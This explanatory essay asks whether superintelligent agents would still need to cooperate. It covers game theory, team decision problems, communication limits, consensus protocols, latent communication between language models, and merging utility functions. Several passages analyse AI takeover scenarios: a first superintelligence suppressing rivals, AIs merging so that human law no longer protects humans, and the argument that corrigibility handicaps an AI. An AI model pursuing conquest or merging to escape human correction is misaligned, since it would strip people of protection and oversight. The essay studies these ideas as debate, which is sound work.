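# Will superintelligent agents still need to cooperate?

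## What the question means

A superintelligence is an agent, most likely an artificial one, that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. It is an open question whether several superintelligences sharing a world would need to cooperate with each other, or with humans, in anything like the way humans do now. Some writers think cooperation would become obsolete because such agents would communicate so well, or merge so completely, that no separate parties with anything to settle would remain. Others think the obstacles to cooperation would remain, since very intelligent agents can still want different things, hide what they know and break their promises.

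Part of this disagreement is about the word "obsolete". The slide rule is obsolete because calculators do the same job better, and the buggy whip is obsolete because hardly anyone drives a buggy. Cooperation could become obsolete in the first sense if agents got its benefits by some other means, or in the second if they stopped wanting anything from each other.

"Cooperation" means separate agents acting for mutual benefit where at least one of them could gain, or avoid effort, by not doing so. Two strangers who run for the same doorway when it rains both end up dry, but nobody would say they had cooperated, because neither had any reason to do otherwise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes in a footnote that where no worse outcome was possible, there was no opportunity to cooperate or to fail to cooperate. Oddly, this means a society of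 agents in which nothing could go wrong would contain no cooperation, however much its members helped each other.

### Temptation, doubt and disagreement

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has small standard examples of how cooperation fails. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, each gets a token sentence on a firearms charge. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the game these payoffs, with Tanya's first in each pair:

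| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tanya confesses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Whatever he does, confessing gains her 1 and lowers his payoff by 2. The same is true for him, so both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by staying silent. Mutual confession is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A social dilemma is any situation like this one, in which each agent does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

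The argument doesn't require the players to be stupid or suspicious, and each needs to know only her own payoffs. Even if Tanya and Cinque talk all night, until each is certain that the other will stay silent, each still gets a payoff 1 higher by confessing. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that no improvement in understanding or communication would help, because the players already know everything there is to know. That holds only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. If Tanya would feel terrible about Cinque's long sentence, or if his friends would come after her, they are playing a different game, with different payoffs.

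One argument for cooperating anyway relies on the players being similar. If Cinque is an exact replica of Tanya, they must choose alike, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, and she should stay silent. Critics reply that her choice does not cause his, and that she gains by confessing whatever he does. Philosophers remain divided, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The exact replica case is less far-fetched for software, which can be copied exactly, than for bank robbers.

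In the stag hunt, doubt about what the other hunter will do can prevent cooperation. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, hunting stag together pays 4 each, hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone pays 0. If one hunter goes for the stag, the other does best to join him, since 4 beats 3. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and a safe one. A hunter who thinks his partner is 50% likely to hunt stag expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. He should be more than 75% sure of his partner before he hunts stag, and he knows that his partner is making the same calculation.

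Talking beforehand usually fixes this. Dafoe and colleagues call the announcement "Stag" self-committing because if the listener believes it, she hunts stag, and then the speaker's best move is to do the same. The fix is a little fragile, though. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms considers a version in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunter hunts stag, because there is less competition for the hares. A hunter who has already decided on hare then has a reason to say "Stag" falsely.

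Strictly, the stag hunt is a problem of coordination, or making actions fit together, because neither hunter could gain by deserting a partner who turns up. Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation" broadly enough to include coordination. Coordination can be hard even when all agents want the same thing. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

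The remaining obstacle is disagreement over shares. Suppose two parties can split $100, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. An even split is an equilibrium. So is 75–25, because the best reply to a demand for $75 is to ask for $25, and vice versa. The same is true of every split of the full $100, so knowing the equilibria does not settle who gets what.

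In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements. Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the parties should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is where each of them ends up if the talks fail. If two parties are dividing $100 and both would get nothing without a deal, the rule gives them $50 each. If one of them would keep $20 regardless, the rule maximizes (x − 20)(100 − x), where x is that party's share, which gives that party $60 and the other $40. The rule mostly shifts the dispute to the disagreement point, because each party now has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, or to make sure the other would do badly.

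Better communication would help the hunters a great deal, but it would not help the prisoners. The two claimants might understand each other perfectly and still both want the same ten dollars.

### Routes to obsolescence

Claims that superintelligent agents will outgrow cooperation come in several versions, and they rest on quite different premises.

One version of the question is only about communication. The agents would share so much information, so quickly, that the group would act as one without having to negotiate. That would solve the stag hunt, but it would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma only if the agents also wanted the same things, which fast communication does not guarantee.

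Agents could go further and merge, replacing themselves with a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. They might do this by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that represent what each of them wants. The original agents would no longer exist, so they would not need treaties or laws between them, and the merged agent would have no one to divide the $100 with. But before the merger, someone would have to decide how much weight each agent's goals get, which looks a lot like the division game again.

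Another route is automatic enforcement, which makes agreements binding. Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" when its players cannot make binding agreements, however friendly they are. An agent can bind itself with a commitment, which is a promise it cannot break or would lose by breaking. Suppose Tanya commits to stay silent if and only if Cinque does. He then gets a payoff of 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, so he stays silent. Software may have unusual ways of making such commitments. Critch studies programs that read each other's source code before they play, and proves that suitable programs will cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

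Agents that can bind themselves to a deal no longer need to trust each other. A seller who knows that the buyer's money is in escrow doesn't need to judge the buyer's character. Whether such agents still cooperate depends partly on the definition. In the strict sense, carrying out the deal no longer counts as cooperation once neither side can gain by defecting. But the parties still had to agree to be bound and settle the terms, and either could have held out for better ones, so they seem to have cooperated earlier, when they made the deal.

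A self-sufficient agent gains nothing from partners, so it has no use for them. A theorem in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes an extreme case, an economy of two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans in which anything either AI sells is worth strictly more to any buyer than anything either human sells. In equilibrium, the AI agents buy nothing from the humans, because an AI that did so could do better by switching that spending to itself. The humans buy nothing from the AI agents either. This result depends heavily on the assumption about what each side can sell, which economists have reasons to doubt. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose view Mohseni reports, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into computing, it might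 be profitable to starve humans in order to make more AI.

In Mohseni's own model, self-sufficiency is a matter of degree. An AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. If humans get too small a share to keep supplying labor and infrastructure, the AI's productivity drops to a fraction θ of its full level, so a higher θ means a more self-sufficient AI. Suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need a quarter of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI gives them that quarter, it keeps 75% of its full output, assuming a quarter is also enough to keep the labor and infrastructure going. An AI that cares nothing for humans therefore does better by cooperating than by working alone only if θ is below 0.75. Above that, no split leaves both sides better off than they would have been without each other.

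An agent that needs nothing from a neighbor can still be threatened by it, however. Mohseni counts two sources of leverage: supplying something the other side depends on, and being able to harm it. Two self-sufficient superintelligences within reach of each other would have lost the first kind but might keep plenty of the second. They would still have an excellent reason to agree not to fight, though they would have no reason to trade. Self-sufficiency therefore weakens the case for trade much more than the case for truces, at least between agents of similar strength.

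An agreement can leave a weak party worse off than it was before the other party arrived. In the 60–40 split, suppose the party that gets $40 previously had $50 and would lose all of it in a fight. Both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but the weaker one ends up with $10 less than if they had never met.

Conquest also belongs on the list, although it would remove the problem of cooperation between superintelligent agents without solving it. *The Second Superintelligence* predicts that the first superintelligence will expand rapidly and will be inclined to stop rivals with different goals from establishing themselves. If it succeeded, it would have no other superintelligent agent to cooperate with.

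Conquest can be hard to tell apart from very successful cooperation from the outside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a power that could stop destructive competition. *utopia in the fog* points out that he applies it not only to a lone superintelligence but also to a global governing body, which could be the product of an agreement, or even a set of moral codes. Writers have given the single-AI world more attention than its alternative. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) calls the case of trillions of AIs underexplored and acknowledges that little is known about what it would look like.

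### What it would mean for cooperation to grow stronger

The opposite prediction is that superintelligence would reinforce cooperation, with more agreements among more parties, by lowering the transaction costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing the agreement. These costs prevent many small deals today. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver might gladly make room, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. Human drivers have no practical way to make that deal in the two seconds available, but self-driving cars might.

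When two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games they could be playing. Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Adding a third player to a game of pure conflict typically gives at least one pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. The word "reinforced" can therefore mislead, because agents that got much better at making deals with each other might also get better at shutting others out. Cooperation among AIs could then grow while cooperation between AIs and humans declined.

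In an early framework for research in this area, Dafoe and colleagues sorted the abilities behind cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means taking into account what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind it. They imagine a researcher who is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague works on it with her. The colleague strictly prefers one of the problems. If the first researcher doesn't know this, she may choose the other problem, leaving both of them worse off.

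Communication requires a shared vocabulary, and it gets harder as interests diverge. Its weakest form is cheap talk, which means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who hears "I'm going straight" can pretend not to have heard. Commitment helps in such cases, because if one driver visibly cannot turn the wheel, the other's best choice is to swerve.

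Institutions are the rules, norms and conventions around the agents, from driving on the left to constitutional law. They can change the game the agents are playing. If the prisoners expect to face the same choice repeatedly, with no fixed end, a strategy such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can make it in each prisoner's interest to cooperate. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Dafoe and colleagues, conjectures that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the problem.

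Dafoe and colleagues give a theoretical case where having more of these abilities leads to less cooperation, so a superintelligence would not necessarily cooperate more. Suppose two players will repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, and both know it, know that the other knows it, and so on ten levels deep. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Players whose knowledge stops a few levels short cannot complete this reasoning and may keep cooperating.

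People define "cooperation" differently, and the choice of definition can settle the question in advance. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) treats cooperative intelligence as a skill, the ability to achieve mutual gains with many different partners in many different settings, which an agent could in principle perfect. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals. It is much harder for cooperation in this second sense to become obsolete, because wherever agents affect each other and more than one equilibrium is available, they will end up in one of them, however intelligent they are. Only merging, conquest or complete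 isolation would end this selection.

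## Agents that share a goal and can communicate freely

The idea that communication could replace cooperation is most plausible for agents that already want the same thing. Economists call such a group a team, which Radner (2018) defines in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. In a firm, for example, two managers might both want the highest profit, but one sets the price after seeing what customers want, while the other sets production after seeing what materials cost. The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed in works such as *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958), studies which member should get which information and make which decision, and what rule each should follow.

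Because team members share a goal, none of them can gain by letting the others down. They therefore don't cooperate in the strict sense, whether or not they have communicated, but they still have to coordinate.

Suppose each of two agents sees one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and both must name the XOR of the two bits, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Without communicating, neither agent has any evidence about the other's bit, so any answer it gives is right half the time, however intelligent it is. The two therefore cannot both be right more than half the time. They can reach that limit by agreeing beforehand to always say 0, whereas if they guessed separately, both would be right only a quarter of the time. If each sends the other its bit, both are always right.

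### When a team becomes one decision-maker

Computer scientists model longer problems of this kind as decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, every agent gets its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and chooses an action. The actions together determine the probability of each next state and a reward that the whole team shares. An agent's policy specifies what it will do after each history of its own observations. The team looks for the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. With one agent, the problem is an ordinary POMDP.

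Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, as long as there are fewer steps than states. Even writing down and checking a proposed solution to a NEXP-complete problem can take exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The single-agent version is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for one agent and most likely doubly exponential time for two.

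Their proof illustrates the extra difficulty with a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles, when only certain tiles may sit next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules, for instance if both agents saw the same square but named different tiles. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so to be sure of not losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a valid covering of the entire grid. If the grid has 2²⁰ squares on each side, the environment needs only 80 coin flips to pick two squares, but the agents must agree on tiles for about a trillion. If they could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit.

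Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model. They assumed that every message arrives instantly and without error, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If sending messages also carries no penalty, the agents can do no better than report everything they observe at every step. This is because agents that have reported everything can work out what each of them would have said under any other scheme, even one with strategic silences or lies, and then act exactly as they would have acted under it.

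Once every agent has every observation, the team faces the same problem as a single agent that sees everything the members see and controls everything they do. The worst-case difficulty falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If the pooled observations always reveal the exact state of the world, it falls further, to P-complete, which means that the time needed grows only as a power of the number of states. Pynadath and Tambe's results for each case are as follows, with P the easiest class and NEXP the hardest:

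| | Every agent sees the whole state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave some doubt | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Messages may cost something | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

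Communication makes no difference when every agent already sees everything, or when nobody has anything to report. In between, it makes an enormous difference.

This is about the strongest formal argument that communication could make cooperation obsolete. A thousand agents with free and perfect communication would make the same decisions as a single agent. But planning for a single agent can still be extremely hard, and even a P-complete problem can be impractical to solve if the number of states is huge. The model also assumes that the agents share a reward, and does not show that communication would give them one.

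### Price, distance and bandwidth

Messages are rarely quite free, because sending one uses energy and time and the recipient has to process it. In the worst case, the problems in the table's middle row are no easier than those without communication, because they include some in which messages use too many resources to be worth sending. When messages use fewer resources, designers rely on rules of thumb. STEAM, a teamwork system that Pynadath and Tambe analyze, has an agent announce that the team has reached its goal only if the expected loss from leaving the others uninformed exceeds the loss from sending the message. If there is a 10% chance of a mix-up that would reduce the team's reward by 50, the announcement is worth making if it reduces the reward by less than 5. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM still tends to communicate too much in a significant range of settings. Working out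 exactly whether to make even this one announcement can take time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Messages can't be instant either, because nothing travels faster than light. The delay matters more for faster thinkers. The last column below gives the one-way delay as it would seem to an agent that thinks a million times faster than a human:

| Destination | Distance | Delay at the speed of light | Delay as it would seem to the fast agent |
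|---|---|---|---|
| Across a large data center | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| The far side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours |
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Mars | 55–400 million km | 3–22 minutes | 6–42 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

If the two agents in the XOR example were on Earth and Mars and had a minute to answer, their messages would arrive too late and they would again succeed half the time. Engineers deal with this kind of delay when operating spacecraft by sending plans ahead and letting the spacecraft handle surprises by itself. The spacecraft then makes its own decisions based on its own information, so the team is no longer a single decision-maker.

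Complete sharing also requires enough bandwidth. Suppose each agent sees 20 random bits, and both must name the XOR of every matching pair. To be certain of success, they need to send all 20 bits each way. If there is only time for 10, they can do no better than one success in 1,024, because each agent has to guess the 10 bits it hasn't received. Many tasks, however, need only a summary. If the agents only had to say whether the total number of 1s was odd or even, one bit each way would be enough, however many bits each had seen. A team can therefore save a lot of bandwidth by working out in advance what its members will need to know.

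### Messages that might not arrive

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals have camped their forces on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy might capture the messenger. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will.

General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgment. Now B doesn't know whether A received the acknowledgment, so A must acknowledge that, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that no number of messages is enough to guarantee that they attack together. Suppose some plan worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it leads to an attack. Whoever sent the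 last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The attack therefore needs one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption. A plan that needs no messages won't work either, because B would not have heard about the attack. So a plan can guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone only if neither ever attacks.

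More intelligent generals would do no better, because Halpern and Moses already assume that each general knows everything that follows from what he has seen, however long it would take him to work out. But the result applies only if the generals demand a guarantee that they will attack together. Suppose General A sends five messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. A attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if any messenger arrives. A then attacks alone only once in 100,000 attempts on average, a risk most armies would accept.

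Uncertainty about timing causes a similar problem even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the recipient has it. The recipient can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it must allow that the sender may still be waiting. Each further layer of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another ε seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly ε, and everyone knew this, the message would become common knowledge after ε seconds. A shared clock also solves the problem, as long as the message includes the time of sending and everyone knows the maximum delay.

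Real clocks and networks are always slightly imprecise, so strictly speaking real systems never gain new common knowledge. Halpern and Moses apply this to people too, because nobody can be sure exactly when everyone else has understood an announcement. But few tasks require perfectly simultaneous action. The sites of a distributed database, for example, can record the same transaction at slightly different moments, as long as nothing goes wrong in the short interval when their records disagree.

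A 1989 paper by the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggests that rare message failures can be much more damaging than this. In a simplified version of his electronic mail game, Ann and Bob can each attack or stay home. Conditions are good on half of all days, and only Ann can see when. If both attack on a good day, each gains 1. Anyone who attacks alone, or on a bad day, loses 2, and anyone who stays home gets 0. On good days, Ann's computer automatically emails Bob's, Bob's confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

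If Bob gets no message, he stays home, because it is probably a bad day. If Ann's computer has sent its first email and received no reply, either the email went missing, which has probability ε, or the reply did, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that Bob got nothing is therefore 1/(2 − ε), which is slightly more than half. If Ann attacks, she can expect at best about ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so she stays home. If Bob has received one email and nothing since, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that his confirmation went missing and that Ann is therefore staying home, so he stays home too. The same reasoning works for any number of confirmations, so Ann and Bob never attack, even if only one email in a billion goes missing and a hundred have already got through.

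*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) avoids the problem by having a mediator inform both players on equal terms. For example, if a mediator emailed both Ann and Bob on good days, and each attacked on receiving the email, a recipient would expect a payoff of (1 − ε) − 2ε from attacking, which is positive as long as fewer than a third of emails are lost.

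Rare message failures are so damaging in Rubinstein's game only because Ann and Bob are not a team, and each ignores how their own caution hurts the other. An unreliable channel would do a team much less harm. Suppose Ann and Bob shared every gain and loss, so that both lost 2 if either attacked alone. They agree that Ann will attack on every good day and that Bob will attack whenever the first email arrives. If Ann gets no reply, attacking gives her about −½ on average, but staying home would give her about −1, because there is nearly a 50% chance that Bob got the email and will attack. So Ann attacks as agreed. On good days the plan gives each of them 1 − 3ε on average, which is 0.97 if one email in a hundred goes missing.

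### Members that crash or lie

Teams can also lose members. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of machines that must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. Every message eventually arrives intact but can take any length of time. The machines have no synchronized clocks, and one of them might stop without warning. The paper proves that every protocol has some possible run in which the group never decides.

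The other machines cannot tell whether a silent machine has died or is just slow. If they wait, they might wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it might already have settled on the other value. The proof shows that some starting positions leave the result open, and that an unlucky order of messages can keep it open indefinitely. More processing power doesn't help, because the proof holds even if each machine has unlimited storage and infinitely many internal states.

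The theorem assumes that the machines cannot measure delay and that they follow fixed rules without randomness. Engineers can drop either assumption. If they know the longest possible delay, they can treat a machine that stays silent for longer as dead. They can also let machines make random choices, in which case the group can reach a decision with probability 1, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Widely used protocols such as Paxos instead never allow two conflicting decisions but may stall when the network is unreliable. Fischer and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that such problems are unsolvable in practice.

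A machine that sends false messages is harder to handle than one that stops. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease prove that if the generals communicate only by oral messages, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing on a plan if and only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors, or 31 to withstand 10. With three generals and one traitor, a loyal general might hear "attack" from one colleague and hear from the other that the first had said "retreat", and he can't tell which of them is lying. Signatures that nobody can forge prevent a traitor from misreporting what someone else said. With these signatures and a known limit on message delays, the two-thirds requirement disappears.

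Lamport and colleagues used traitors to represent malfunctioning computer components, which have no goals, so the problem can also arise in a team whose members began with a shared goal. A thousand copies of the same superintelligence could all start with one goal, and a few could later be corrupted or tampered with. The others would need some way to avoid being misled by them.

### Sharing internal states instead of text

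Language models that work together usually exchange text, so one model has to put its intermediate results into words and the other has to process those words from the beginning. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a way to pass internal results directly. As a language model reads text, it stores numerical representations of each piece in a key-value cache, which it uses to choose its next words. The method transforms one model's cache into a form that another can use and fuses it with the second model's own cache. The paper reports consistently better performance and efficiency than communication by text, across a range of tasks and pairs of models.

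*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) removes text from agents' reasoning as well as their messages. In its system, LatentMAS, agents reason in internal representations instead of words and pass their working memory to one another without loss. The method requires no extra training. On reasoning and generation benchmarks, LatentMAS was more accurate than both text-based teams and strong single models. It was also faster and used fewer tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

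*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) addresses a more basic problem, which is that a "thought" recovered from a model might be a mixture of several. It treats each agent's output as an unknown function of hidden variables. Under its assumptions, it proves that the variables shared by any two agents can be separated from all the others, though not labeled or put in their original order. Comparing pairs of agents then shows which agents share which thoughts, and how far the agents agree.

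These methods bring language models closer to the complete communication in Pynadath and Tambe's model, but passing caches requires access to the models' internals, which companies that sell models as online services don't normally give to outsiders. A cache also contains far more data than the text it represents, which may not matter inside a data center but would over a slow link to Mars. We also can't tell from better performance on shared benchmark tasks how agents would use such a channel if their goals differed.

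Agents that share a goal have no motive to work against each other, but they can still coordinate poorly, as the economist Robin Hanson has pointed out. The coding agents in CooperBench did so while working on the same project. For superintelligences in the same building, with good clocks and few faulty members, coordination problems might be small enough to ignore. Over interplanetary distances, members of even a perfectly loyal team would have to make many decisions without consulting each other.

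## Merging several agents into one

A team with free communication can act as one agent because its members already want the same thing. Agents with different goals would first have to adopt a shared goal, and some writers expect superintelligences to do this on purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the AIs meet, both have reasons to avoid war. Either might lose everything, both would build weapons with resources they could have made into paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might even be able to destroy the universe. And if both can predict who would win, there is little point in fighting.

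Alexander's alternative is a "values handshake", in which the AIs agree on a compromise between their goals. Suppose the paperclip AI would win the war 60% of the time, and the war would destroy 30% of the available matter. War would then give the paperclip AI 42% of the matter on average and the thumbtack AI 28%. Both would do better under any peaceful split that gives the paperclip AI between 42% and 72%.

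An ordinary peace treaty might not hold, though. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, gives an example with two countries. Everyone knows that the stronger country would conquer the weaker one with 90% probability, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die to decide the outcome. But if the weaker country wins the roll, the stronger one can invade anyway, which raises the chance of conquest from 90% to 99%. The weaker country could surrender in return for compensation, but its new rulers could take the compensation back. Merging would avoid these problems because neither side would still exist to break the deal.

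### Hanson's hope for law and Dai's answer

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson argues that people worry too much about whether future robots will share human values. He points out that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices, people they know and like, and protection from theft and violence, and would not base the decision on how residents answer surveys about their values. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will have few skills to sell, much like retirees, and will most need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots keep the peace with them using the same law that the robots use among themselves.

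His later posts add conditions. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that humans and robots live among each other, so that many natural alliances include both. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he says that robots that gain power gradually and respect the law at each step would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees.

All this relies on the robots needing the law for themselves. A robot that robs a human then weakens a system that also stops other robots from robbing it. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) attacks exactly this point. With the mechanism that he describes in the discussion below the post, the argument is roughly:

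1. AIs will be able to represent their goals in a form that they can combine, such as utility functions.
2. They will be able to combine these goals in a way that each of them can verify, either by modifying themselves or by jointly building a successor that pursues the compromise.
3. They will hand over their resources to the result.
4. The merged agent will have no one left to keep the peace with, so AIs will have no reason to use laws among themselves.

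If so, preserving human law into the age of AI would not protect humans, because the AIs would have stopped using it.

Dai says that humans can't merge like this. Commenters suggested that they can to some extent, by raising children together, and that noble families often arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. Dai replied that parents generally hand over their resources as late as possible, whereas the AIs he describes would do it as soon as possible.

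One commenter compared Hanson's hope to that of a Native American leader who expects protection from the laws that European nations use among themselves. The Europeans fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of the world between them. Another commenter pointed out that they never achieved peace among themselves. The comparison counts against Hanson's hope, because the European powers left weaker nations out of their treaties. But it doesn't support Dai's prediction of merging either, because those powers kept their separate interests and still needed treaties with each other.

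*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how law could protect the weak even among very unequal agents. Whenever a strong agent tries to dominate a weak one, a much stronger majority crushes the attacker. This works until the majority decides to dominate the weak itself. Majorities today could often take a small group's property but mostly don't. Humans are probably safe among robots if the reasons for this restraint apply to agents in general, but may not be if the reasons are human traits such as empathy or conformism. Dai's argument adds that the arrangement could also fail if the majority merges and no longer needs it. But the merging would have to be nearly complete, because if a thousand AIs merged into twenty, those twenty might still want laws.

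Some AI safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let humans shut them down or change how they work. Dai concludes that a corrigible AI would have trouble merging with one that isn't, because the other AI would be agreeing to a compromise that humans could later rewrite. Corrigible AIs would therefore be at a disadvantage if merging makes AIs more competitive.

### Choosing the weights

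The usual proposal is that the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of the original utility functions:

w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much A's goals count.

Suppose A and B have 100 units of matter between them. A's utility is the number of A's favorite good that exists, and each one takes 1 unit of matter to make. B's utility is the number of B's favorite good, and each of those takes 2 units. The merged agent will spend each unit of matter wherever it adds the most weighted utility:

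| A's weight | Gain per unit spent on A's good | Gain per unit spent on B's good | What the merged agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 of A's good |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 100 of A's good |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Any mixture |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 50 of B's good |

No choice of weights makes the merged agent prefer an even split. Equal weights give B nothing, even though they sound fair. Only when A's weight is exactly 1/3 is the agent indifferent between all splits, including giving everything to A or everything to B.

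To get around this, a commenter in an earlier discussion of merging proposed that the parties bargain over the probabilities of different weights and then draw one set at random. If A and B flip a fair coin for all the matter, A expects 50 of its good on average and B expects 25, the same amounts they would get by dividing the matter equally. The problem also shrinks if each agent cares less about extra goods the more it already has. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of the number of its goods, equal weights give two-thirds of the matter to A and one-third to B.

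"Equal weights" is also ambiguous, because utility functions have no natural unit. B could count each of its goods as two points instead of one without changing what it wants, and equal weights would then leave the merged agent indifferent. A and B might agree to rescale both functions so that each runs from 0, when that agent gets no matter, to 1, when it gets all of it. But this helps B, and A could reasonably ask why it should accept this rule rather than another.

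In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions, plus a constant. This rules out giving it a fairer goal of some other form. The conditions are that the original agents and the merged agent all maximize expected utility and agree about the probabilities of events, and that the merged agent is indifferent between two options whenever all the original agents are. If the merged agent also prefers any option that is better for one of the original agents and no worse for the others, all the weights must be positive.

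Suppose instead that the merged agent maximizes the number of A's goods multiplied by the number of B's. It will divide the matter equally, for a score of 50 × 25 = 1,250. It will refuse to flip a coin for all the matter, because the loser would have no goods and the score would be zero. Now suppose that making both goods requires two factories, which waste 2 units of matter. Dividing the rest equally gives A 49 goods and B 24.5, while the coin flip still gives them 50 and 25 on average. Both A and B would prefer the coin flip, but the merged agent would still refuse it.

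Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so A and B still have to bargain over them before merging can remove the conflict between them. A great deal can depend on the weights they choose, as in the table, where the difference between 0.34 and 0.32 decides who gets everything.

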